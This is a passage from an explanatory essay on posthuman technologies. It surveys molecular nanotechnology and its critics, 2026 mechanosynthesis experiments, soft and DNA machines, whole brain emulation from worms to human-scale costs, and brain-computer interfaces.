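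The committee found molecular manufacturing hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of its key ideas. Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The speed, error rate and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to current studies of space elevators. The comparison was fair to both sides, since space rockets were later built and space elevators have not been. The committee recommended funding experiments.

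The chapter also undermines Smalley's point about water. The protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis works in a non-watery region under a very strong electric field, and chemists had begun to engineer enzymes for conditions outside the cell.

### Why small machines in water are soft

Jones accepted the argument from biology but drew a different lesson from it. Cells are full of machines, but they look nothing like gearboxes. He attributed this to the physics of small objects in warm water, where three effects that engineers can often neglect become dominant.

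Very small machines would have to cope with viscosity, Brownian motion and surface forces. Viscosity would stop a ball one micrometre in radius, swimming at 30 micrometres a second, in less than the width of an atom once it stopped pushing. A machine this small can't rely on momentum and must push all the time to keep moving. Brownian motion, the jostling by surrounding molecules, moves a particle one micrometre wide by roughly its own width every second, in a random direction. Surface forces matter more as things shrink, because a small object has a lot of surface for its volume, and parts that touch tend to stick.

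Even in a vacuum, heat makes solid parts vibrate. The tip of an arm that behaves like a spring of stiffness *k* at absolute temperature *T* typically strays by √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*k*), where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of an atom's width. An arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre strays by 0.2 nanometres and could easily hit the wrong atom. Drexler chose diamond because its stiffness limits this motion.

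Cells are made of floppy materials and make use of the jostling of molecules around them. Their parts come together through random motion, and many of their machines work by changing shape when another molecule binds to them. Jones called these "soft machines". The closest thing so far to a medical nanobot is of this type, a particle that assembles itself and responds to its surroundings. Such particles came out of research on cancer drugs, and they carried messenger RNA into cells in the Moderna and BioNTech Covid vaccines.

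### Jones's six challenges

In 2005 Jones turned his doubts into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, published on Soft Machines. It is still one of the most useful criticisms of Drexler's scheme because Jones states what evidence would answer each question.

1. Small parts are mostly surface, and atoms at a surface often rearrange themselves. Some tiny diamond clusters acquire a skin resembling graphite. Jones asked for quantum-chemical calculations on actual machine parts.
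2. Parts tremble, and so do their mountings. Drexler had calculated the tremor at the tip of one arm, but Jones wanted simulations of a complicated machine in which everything moved.
3. Rubbing surfaces turn motion into heat. Where Jones could compare Drexler's estimates of friction with simulations, the estimates were much too low. A machine packed with moving surfaces might get hot enough to make its parts less stable.
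4. The machines need a motor. Drexler had sketched an ingenious electrostatic one, but it relied on electrons jumping across tiny gaps, and a slight tremor changes that current a great deal. Jones asked for a design specified atom by atom.
5. Stray molecules would react with the works, so the machines must run in an extremely good vacuum. They must also take in raw materials, and a medical device has to do so in blood. Jones asked for a rigid valve that admits one chosen molecule and keeps out all water and oxygen. The pumps in cell membranes are flexible and let some of the wrong molecules through.
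6. Somebody has to get there from present tools. Robert Freitas, a leading advocate, wanted to improve probe microscopes until they could perform mechanosynthesis. Drexler preferred to begin with soft machines in water and use them to build harder ones. Jones could not see how anyone would cross from one environment to the other.

The fifth challenge matters most for posthumans. A factory could sit inside a steel vacuum chamber, but a nanobot in the brain would have to carry its own vacuum through a fluid full of proteins, salts and oxygen.

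The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group working towards diamond-based factories, added the concerns of Jones and Moriarty to its list of unsolved problems. In the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones was later asked about progress. He knew of some simulation work on the first three challenges, though it seemed to have stopped around 2008, and of none on the motor or the valve.

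Jones never claimed to have refuted Drexler. Prisco (2016), in *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones*, quotes him as saying that the problems do not amount to "a definitive proof" of failure, and that he expected a radical nanotechnology to arrive, perhaps by another path.

In *The slow road to digital matter*, posted on Soft Machines between late December 2025 and early June 2026, Jones asked why the "full molecular nanotechnology" that Kurzweil had expected by about 2025 had not come. He doubted that hostile senior scientists were to blame, as some advocates claim, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a career and an American quarrel would hardly have stopped laboratories in China. He thought the practical difficulties were worse than Drexler's followers had supposed, and that those followers had probably copied the wrong things from biology.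 If the second explanation is right, he wrote, it is not clear that AI will help. He did not think people had made much progress on the six challenges.

### Placing atoms in 2026

That judgement is already out of date on the sixth challenge. In May 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported the kind of step that Freitas had wanted. Freitas co-wrote the paper, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026).

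A scanning tunnelling microscope normally holds a sharp metal tip over a flat sample and measures a tiny current between them. The company reversed this arrangement. Its tools are tall molecules standing on a flat piece of silicon, and the microscope moves the workpiece, a second flat piece of silicon, above them. Each tool is a small carbon cage with three legs and a germanium atom at the top. The germanium carries a pair of carbon atoms, which an iodine atom caps until the pair is needed.

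Hydrogen covers the silicon workpiece and keeps it from reacting. The operators first remove two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, which leaves two reactive spots. They strip the iodine from a tool, line it up with the spots and switch off the voltage, so that only mechanical movement drives the reaction. Then they bring the surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, drawing back after each one to look for a change. At some point the tool's carbon pair bonds to the silicon. As the surfaces separate, the pair's bond to the tool's germanium breaks and the pair stays on the workpiece.

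The team placed nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. It also joined new pairs to old ones to make chains of four carbon atoms, a structure that nobody had reported on silicon before. One sequence of four steps gave these results:

| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
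| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Together, the four yields give about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without a fault. At 93% per step, a run of a hundred steps would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. The micrometre-wide cube would take about 88 billion steps, and a 50% chance of making it perfectly would require an error rate of about one in 130 billion. A sensible design would tolerate some faults and correct others, but there would still be an enormous gap between these yields and the reliability the cube requires.

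In these experiments, simple mechanical motion produced precise chemistry in a vacuum more than nine times out of ten overall, which Smalley, in his last argument, said it would not do. The sticky-finger problem did not prevent it, since the carbon usually stayed where the team wanted it. But Smalley was right that much depends on the surroundings. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of tool on bare silicon with no prepared spots. It delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%) and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

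The same team then put that failure to use. They replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon to strengthen the bond that had been breaking, and they shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin (−269 °C) and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). These 163 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. The operators could also pick up loose silicon atoms left on the surface, an early form of error correction.

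Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium bond was very slightly stronger than the silicon bond that had to survive, but in the laboratory the germanium bond was usually the one that broke. This result supports Jones's earlier call for frequent checks of simulation against experiment.

Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) reports that Damian Allis, a chemist who had worked on the theory for over 22 years, hoped the results might end the controversy. They should settle whether mechanosynthesis can happen at all. But Smalley's list is still short, with carbon pairs, silicon and hydrogen on it, and nobody has used the method to make a moving part. The carbon placements were also made at 4 kelvin. By the formula for a trembling arm, cooling from room temperature to 4 kelvin reduces the tremor almost ninefold, and a machine in a living brain could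 not be cooled that way.

A related technique is closer to practical use. Operators remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon with a probe tip, let phosphorus atoms settle in the gaps, and bury them under more silicon. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) lists single-atom transistors and small arrays for simulating quantum systems among the results. The technique is relevant to denser computing hardware, but a chip with billions of such transistors would need a far faster manufacturing method.

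### DNA and protein machines

The soft route has produced larger and more varied objects. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about 200 short strands of DNA fold one long viral strand into a chosen shape roughly 100 nanometres across. The designer specifies the sequences, and the strands assemble as the mixture cools. Yield can vary widely with shape: Rothemund counted 90% of his rectangles as well formed, but only 13% of his squares. Jones regards DNA nanotechnology as a working version of digitally specified matter, though only for a narrow range of materials.

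Some of these objects move. In 2022 Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich described a DNA motor that turned at up to 250 revolutions a minute. An alternating electric field drives it. The motor's arm also jiggles randomly, which would be a problem in a diamond gear, but here small obstacles let the jiggling carry the arm forwards more easily than back.

Protein machines designed from scratch are at an earlier stage. David Baker's laboratory in Seattle made proteins that assemble into an axle inside a ring, also in 2022, but no fuel turned the axle in a chosen direction. Altering a natural machine is easier. The National Research Council had already described a version of the rotating part of ATP synthase that stopped when researchers added zinc and started again when they removed it.

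Looking back in July 2026, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in his online notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995) that even people inspired by Drexler had ended up with technology that was "wet, stochastic and dirty". *Engines of Creation* had won him over in about 1990, and he still thought the book had been worth writing.

### Robots and capillaries

Kurzweil needed robots with their own sensors, power supply and computer, and none of these molecular machines has all three. In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan reported robots that do. Each measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, runs on tiny solar cells, and can sense temperature and follow a program. It swims by using an electric field to push on ions in the surrounding liquid.

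A brain capillary is typically 5 to 8 micrometres wide, and red blood cells often have to bend to get through. The robot's thinnest side is about seven times the width of a 7-micrometre capillary, and its longest side is more than 40 times that width. Its volume is 24,000 times that of a cube 5 micrometres wide.

Making the robot smaller would also leave it with much less power. A robot 5 micrometres wide would have about 1/2,400 of the area for collecting light, and very little light passes through the skull into the brain. It would need another source of energy and a computer that could run on much less power.

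The particles in the Covid vaccines are about 100 nanometres wide and would pass easily through any capillary. But they drift with the blood, and they cannot run a program or send back a signal.

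## Scanning and copying a human brain

Copying a brain does not require nanobots if the scan may destroy the original. In whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, engineers would slice up a particular brain, map it in fine detail, and use the map to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would have. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for this after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the progress since then.

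A human brain has general intelligence, so an accurate enough copy would have it too, even if nobody could explain how it worked. Sandberg and Bostrom thought engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, but little understanding of the whole. Engineers would still need some theory to decide which data mattered and to test the result.

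In both works, a simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal processes that cause the behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain any memory the writer had of the event.

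### From tissue to a running model

The work has six stages:

1. Preserve the tissue. Chemicals fix the brain's structure, and a machine cuts it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick.
2. Image it. An electron microscope photographs every slice finely enough to show single synapses. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, the tissue sits in a gel that swells until an ordinary light microscope can show the same detail, along with coloured labels on chosen proteins.
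3. Trace the neurons. AI programs follow each fibre from slice to slice, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them.
4. Infer how each part behaves. The map gives the position of a synapse but not its exact strength or speed. Biotechnology helps here with proteins that glow when a neuron is active, so that researchers can record living neurons and fit the model to the recordings.
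5. Run the model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.
6. Check it against the original. Researchers compare its activity and behaviour with recordings they kept back. They can also use optogenetics, which adds light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons so that a flash of light turns them on or off, and see whether the model reacts as the animal did.

All four NBIC fields contribute to scanning and copying a brain, although electron microscopes are nanotechnology only in the loose sense. Freitas, who attended the Oxford workshop, suggested that medical nanodevices might scan a brain without destroying it. Sandberg and Bostrom instead based their plan on slicing the brain, because slicing already worked on small samples.

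The recordings for stage 4 have to be made while the animal is alive, and the map after it has died. Very few laboratories have obtained both from the same animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded every impulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

### What the 2008 roadmap required

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on "scale separation", which means that small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour only through a few averages or totals. For example, physicists can predict how a laser's beam grows and fades without following each atom. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation is infeasible if brains have no level of description below which the details stop mattering.

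They listed eleven possible levels and estimated the computing power each would need to run a human brain at normal speed. The dates below are for a $1 million machine. The earlier date assumes that prices fall as fast as they were falling for supercomputers, and the later one uses the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Forecast date |
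|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 1 million | 2044–2087 |
| 10 | The position and motion of every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111–2201 |

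Most people at the workshop expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough, which would require scanning the whole brain at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. If level 5 sufficed, Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, after emulations of a worm, an insect or snail, a mouse and a larger mammal. Their earliest date for level 4 was too optimistic, because the first publicly ranked machine to reach 10^18 operations a second appeared in 2022 and cost around $600 million.

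In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. They expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main constraints on large emulations, though they also listed inferring function from a scan as an uncertainty. Zanichelli and colleagues now think the shortage of data is the more fundamental limit.

### A worm with 300 neurons

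*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a map of its wiring, after 15 years of work that included tracing fibres across printed photographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which link cells electrically. The map combined pieces of five worms.

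Forty years later, there is still no emulation of this animal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe several models, each reproducing a small part of what the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a virtual worm that can crawl. In the version they reviewed, signals passed from the neurons to the body but not back, and the worm could not follow a scent, seek a comfortable temperature or learn.

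BAAIWorm, from 2024, does send signals both ways. Its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, using a body with 96 muscles and a detailed model of 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel. The model leaves out more than half of the nervous system. The modellers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and grouped the others with them by function. Nobody had measured the strengths of the synapses, so the modellers chose values that made the network's activity resemble that of real worms.

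Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, without using the worms' wiring. The networks could predict activity at most about 20 seconds ahead. If accuracy kept improving with data at the same rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Such a model would still be a simulation rather than an emulation, however far ahead it could predict.

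Progress has been slow partly because a worm's neurons also communicate outside the connections on the map. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested, because neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that carry such signals, and none of the simulations in the 2025 review includes them. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, so a map of one worm may not fit recordings from another.

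The worm's history shows that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate even one of the simplest nervous systems. It is only weak evidence that emulation is impossible, since researchers have never had most of the measurements a model would need. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### Two maps of the fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The same year, Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 review, and his colleagues turned the connectome into a working model.

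The simulated fly neurons are very simple. Each one adds up its incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that every neuron had the same threshold and timing. The strength of the connection between two neurons was *W* × *s* × *n*, where *n* is the number of synapses from the first to the second, *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is a constant for the whole brain. The team set *W* so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

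With that single adjustable number, 91% of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments on real flies. It correctly predicted that one type of taste neuron inhibits feeding, which was a new finding. The model had no body, gap junctions or slow chemical signals, and its neurons were silent until stimulated. It could not learn because its synapses never changed.

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system and trained the model to detect motion in film clips. They gave it no recordings of neural activity, but its neurons came to respond most strongly to the same directions of motion as the corresponding cells in real flies. This worked only if the model had the correct wiring, with each connection correctly set as excitatory or inhibitory.

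These results are impressive for models with so little molecular detail, but they may not carry over to people. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and largely determines what the circuits do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. Neither model was used to test whether a scan can recover something a particular fly had learned.

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. With this map, a modeller can follow signals from the senses through the brain and out towards the muscles. The finished version appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, and Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented it for Google, a project partner, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*.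 According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), the map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make. Two days after publication, a graduate student, Evan Smith, had connected it to a fly in the game Minecraft with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Similar demonstrations followed. Mineault examined them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those whose code he could find did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement. One virtual fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its author had trained it on a single track, and it could not play others.

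Eon Systems of San Francisco had already made a bigger claim in March 2026, when it announced that it had uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, its model had more than 125,000 neurons and drove a virtual body to perform several behaviours. The company was more cautious in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress".

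Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington replied with a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly's body connected to the worm's connectome. They trained the combination until the worm's network could control the fly, as The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reported. Enough training can make up for the wrong wiring, so lifelike movement is not good evidence that a model's wiring is correct. Shiu's model is stronger evidence because it had only one number to adjust.

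### Mouse cortex and the gap in scale

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a group of American laboratories, published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, which software detected automatically. The team had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so, unusually, the wiring and the activity came from the same animal. Members of the consortium also trained an artificial neural network on similar recordings, and it could predict how neurons would respond to new types of video. They fitted the network to the activity rather than building it from the wiring, so it is another simulation.

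The cubic-millimetre mouse sample is about 0.2% of the animal's brain, and researchers have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. Researchers have fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The difference in the work needed to scan and copy the two brains is even greater, because human neurons are also much larger and have more synapses.

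| | Fly brain | Human brain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,000 | 86 billion | 620,000 |
| Synapses | 50 million | 100 to 1,000 trillion | 2 to 20 million |
| Volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 1.3 million mm³ | about 30 million |
| Images at 10 nm resolution | 80 terabytes | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes | 25 to 35 million |

A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The best compression methods reduce such images up to 128-fold, which would still leave about 16 to 22 million terabytes.

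Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping a neuron at $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The larval fish has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres, so the same price works out at $125 million per cubic millimetre. At that rate, a human brain would cost about $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. To map one for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to just over one cent per neuron.

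People do much of the work. In a 2018 pilot study on the fly, they took an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct each neuron. Proofreading the whole brain for FlyWire took 33 person-years, or about 28 minutes per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. The male fly took 44 person-years, about 32 minutes per neuron, so this part of the work had stopped getting faster. At FlyWire's rate, a human brain would take 20 million person-years. A thousand people could finish in ten years only if they spent less than a second on each neuron.

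Proofreading will therefore have to become almost entirely automatic, which now looks achievable. By 2025 new AI methods had cut some important error rates at least tenfold. Another solution uses expansion microscopy on neurons that each make their own combination of coloured proteins. Software can use these combinations as barcodes to match two fragments of the same cell across a gap.

Running the model is the easier part, at least with simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron. At the same rate, a human brain would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, which would fit on about 4,500 to 9,000 of the AI chips they use for comparison. AI companies already have data centres with many more chips. The connections between the chips would be a bottleneck, and the estimate assumes the model can leave out the brain's molecular detail.

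### Jones and Hanson on levels of detail

Jones, who posed six challenges to Drexler about diamond machinery, also wrote a long post about emulation, *Your mind will not be uploaded*, prompted by the 2014 film *Transcendence*. He thinks the brain is a computer of some sort and that scientists will probably map all the connections in a human brain within decades, but he does not think the map will be enough to upload a mind.

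Jones compared the brain with the processor in a phone. No two processors are identical atom for atom, but engineers can predict what each will do because they designed the components with sharp thresholds, which keep small physical differences from changing the ones and zeros. An emulation of the chip can therefore reproduce its logic and ignore its electrons. Nobody designed the brain, and Jones saw no reason why it should have this kind of "digital abstraction layer". Signals passing through a synapse can physically rebuild it, so the information and the hardware keep changing each other.

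Jones concluded that the basic unit of information processing in living things is the molecule. An ion channel is a protein that changes shape when the voltage around it changes, and a receptor changes shape when a transmitter binds to it. An amoeba has no neurons but finds its food using molecules that work in much the same way. Modellers can replace the molecules with equations for whole neurons and synapses, but the constants in those equations differ between synapses and change over time. Nobody can measure them all in a living brain. A true simulation would have to work at the scale of molecules, and Jones thought no foreseeable computer could run one. On the roadmap's figures, it would take 10^25 times as much computing as level 4.

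The economist Robin Hanson, who had attended the Oxford workshop and later wrote a book about a society of emulated people, argued in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that evolution does design things, and that its designs use abstraction and modules much as engineers' do. Bodies have separate organs, and one main type of muscle serves many purposes. Some chips can also rewire themselves as they run. Hanson argued that a brain need not be copied molecule by molecule just because it is made of molecules, since lungs and bones are too, and people have already made working substitutes for them.

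Hanson's best example was the artificial ear, which about 200,000 people were using when he wrote. It turns sound into signals that the brain can use, and its designers did not have to model the ear's molecules. He thought engineers could copy any signal processor without modeling it at that level. To work reliably, a processor has to keep its signals largely independent of everything else going on inside it, so an engineer needs to copy only the signals and how each part transforms them.

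Artificial ears are good evidence about replacing the brain's inputs but much weaker evidence about copying memory. A cochlear implant, the usual kind of artificial ear, has at most a couple of dozen electrodes in place of about 3,500 sensory cells. The user's brain makes up for the crude signal, though it often needs months to learn to understand what it hears. An emulation would have no original brain to compensate for its flaws, and it would have to preserve what the person had learned.

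Jones's argument also has a gap, because even if everything a brain does depends on molecules, a simulation may not need to model each one. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately describe a nerve impulse, long before anybody knew the structure of an ion channel. The equations work because an impulse depends on the combined effect of many channels. The worm's neuropeptides might allow a similar shortcut. Researchers have found 461 peptide-receptor pairings, and a model could represent these by concentrations, as in level 6, without following single molecules.

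Jones also objected that a dead brain has lost its electrical state. This is a weaker objection, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain shows no electrical activity, and the patients wake with their memories. His point about the constants is much stronger. If the strength of a synapse depends on molecules that a scan does not show, an otherwise perfect map will produce a brain that works badly or does not reproduce the person scanned. Hanson partly conceded this when he wrote that most people who think emulation possible expect scans to need "substantial chemical" resolution. The remaining dispute is over how much chemistry the scan must capture and whether a few numbers for each synapse can summarise it.

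### An experiment that could decide

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation kept the trained response. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals and find out which details matter. Together these proposals would make a good test of Jones's and Hanson's views:

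1. Teach some flies to avoid an odour, and leave others untrained.
2. Record as many neurons as possible in each fly, including while flashes of light turn chosen neurons on and off. Keep some of the recordings back.
3. Preserve and scan the same flies, with labels on the proteins that seem most likely to matter.
4. Build several models of each fly. Begin with the wiring alone, then add the strength of each synapse, then neuropeptides, and then finer chemistry.
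5. See how well each model predicts the recordings that were kept back, and whether the models of trained flies avoid the odour. As a control, repeat the test with another fly's wiring.

Because brains are noisy, no model can be expected to predict a fly's activity better than an earlier recording of the same fly does. If a model with a few numbers per synapse came close to that limit and had the fly's memories, Hanson would be right about flies. If predictions kept improving with each layer of chemistry added to the model, and the memories appeared only in models that tracked the states of individual molecules, the result would favour Jones. The failure of a model based only on wiring would not settle the question, because it might lack only the strength of each synapse.

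The recordings are the main obstacle. Air-filled tubes in a fly's brain scatter light, which makes the deeper neurons hard to see. But most of the cell bodies lie in an outer rind, and Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording from those and using the later scan to identify them. Worms have fewer neurons to record, but they rely unusually heavily on signals outside the synapses, so a failure in worms would be weaker evidence about people.

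### From a copy to a posthuman

A perfect emulation of an ordinary person, running at human speed, would be no more intelligent than that person and so would not be posthuman in Bostrom's sense. Running it much faster could give it what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, and would still require no theory of intelligence.

The extra speed would require much more hardware. Running a level 4 model a thousand times faster than a biological brain would take 10^21 operations a second, and the chips would have to exchange signals a thousand times faster too. Robinett's million-fold speed-up would raise both requirements by another factor of a thousand. In 2008, most large brain simulations ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology.

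To make the copy think better, and not just faster, programmers would have to change it. They could alter one copy, test it, and go back to the saved version if it got worse, which no surgeon can do with a living patient. If the copies were conscious, though, each failed trial might harm the copy being tested.

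## Connecting brains to computers

Kurzweil expects people to enlarge their minds while keeping their brains. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) begins with a line from his 2014 TED talk, in which he predicted nanobots that would "connect our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud". He expected this to happen in the 2030s. The neocortex is the brain's folded outer layer, which handles much of perception, language and planning.

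Anyone who uses a phone already combines a brain with a computer, but Kurzweil claims that a fast enough link would make the two into one larger mind, with the computer taking part in thinking much as one region of the brain works with another. Such a link would have to read from the brain and write to it, and the brain would have to be able to use the computer it was connected to.

### A robot at every synapse

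Martins and colleagues, who include Freitas, worked out what Kurzweil's idea would require. Doctors would inject robots made of a diamond-like material into the bloodstream. The robots would travel to the brain, cross the layer of tightly joined cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of it, and take up their positions. There would be three types:

- **Endoneurobots**, about 2.2 micrometres wide, would sit inside every neuron in the brain, near the place where its impulses start.
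- **Synaptobots**, half a cubic micrometre each, would sit beside each of its roughly 240 trillion synapses. A trillion transport robots would bring them in, 24 at a time, in about ten trips each.
- **Gliabots** would live in the glia, the brain's supporting cells, and help to pass data along.

The synaptobots would transmit a total of about 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second, or about 230 bits per second each. Optical fibres with a total volume of 30 cubic centimetres would carry the data out of the brain to a supercomputer connected to the cloud. In 2019, Martins and colleagues thought this conceivable within 20 to 30 years.

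Nobody can build such robots. The smallest programmable robot so far has about six million times the volume of a synaptobot. An average neuron would also have to hold 2,800 synaptobots, which would fill a tenth of the volume the paper gives for a typical neuron. Heat would be a bigger problem. A good optical link in a data centre uses roughly a trillionth of a joule per bit. At that rate, moving the data would take 55,000 watts inside the head, while the brain itself runs on about 20.

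Sending one person's data outside the head would take 345 cables like MAREA, which carries 160 trillion bits per second across the Atlantic. Martins and colleagues propose that the system select only the data relevant to each use. This would greatly reduce the data leaving the head, but not the data the synaptobots first have to pass on. A synthetic neocortex would also have to be fairly close by, because a signal takes about 90 milliseconds to travel between New York and London and back, far longer than one usually takes to cross the brain.

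A much smaller link might be enough. The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy, one half often can't report what the other has seen. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second. At that rate, the whole bundle carries about two billion bits per second, roughly a 27-millionth of what Martins and colleagues wanted. But an artificial copy would need 200 million separate contacts, and Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, uses 1,024 electrodes.

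### From electrode to text

Present interfaces read a small sample of neurons and rely on software to guess what the user is trying to do. BrainGate, a long-running American research programme, tested a typing system on two people with paralysis. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes the method, which works roughly like this:

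1. The user tries to press a key on an imaginary keyboard. The finger does not move, but the motor cortex, which controls movement, still produces the pattern of activity for that keystroke.
2. Electrodes in the motor cortex pick up the small voltage changes that occur when nearby neurons fire.
3. A computer measures the activity at each electrode over short intervals.
4. A decoder, an AI model trained on patterns from known attempts, estimates which letter the user meant.
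5. A language model corrects unlikely sequences of letters and puts the text on the screen.

The participants needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate the system. One reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that this participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. The other had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and typed more slowly.

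The decoder needs only a reliable association between patterns of brain activity and letters, so it can work even if nobody understands how the brain represents a keystroke. Users can also see its mistakes and adjust.

### Why writing to the brain is harder

A decoder can work from a few hundred neurons because many others carry related information. Stimulation lacks this advantage because current from an electrode excites any cells and passing fibres that are close enough, whatever their functions, and makes them fire together in a way they rarely would naturally. Too much current can damage tissue or cause a seizure, and even a safe pulse can mask the faint signals that nearby electrodes record.

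Another obstacle is that nobody knows which pattern of brain activity would give a particular person the idea of a square root. Engineers can check a decoded letter against the one the user meant. For simple sensations, researchers stimulate a spot and ask what it felt like. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, describes one type of visual implant as producing about 100 tiny flashes of light. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he concedes that spoken descriptions would probably be more useful to a blind person than the implant.

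Even crude signals can help. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain whenever the robotic hand he was controlling touched something. His median time for moving an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. The feedback was useful because he needed to know when the hand had made contact, but sending that signal is much simpler than sending a thought.

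### The devices of 2025 and 2026

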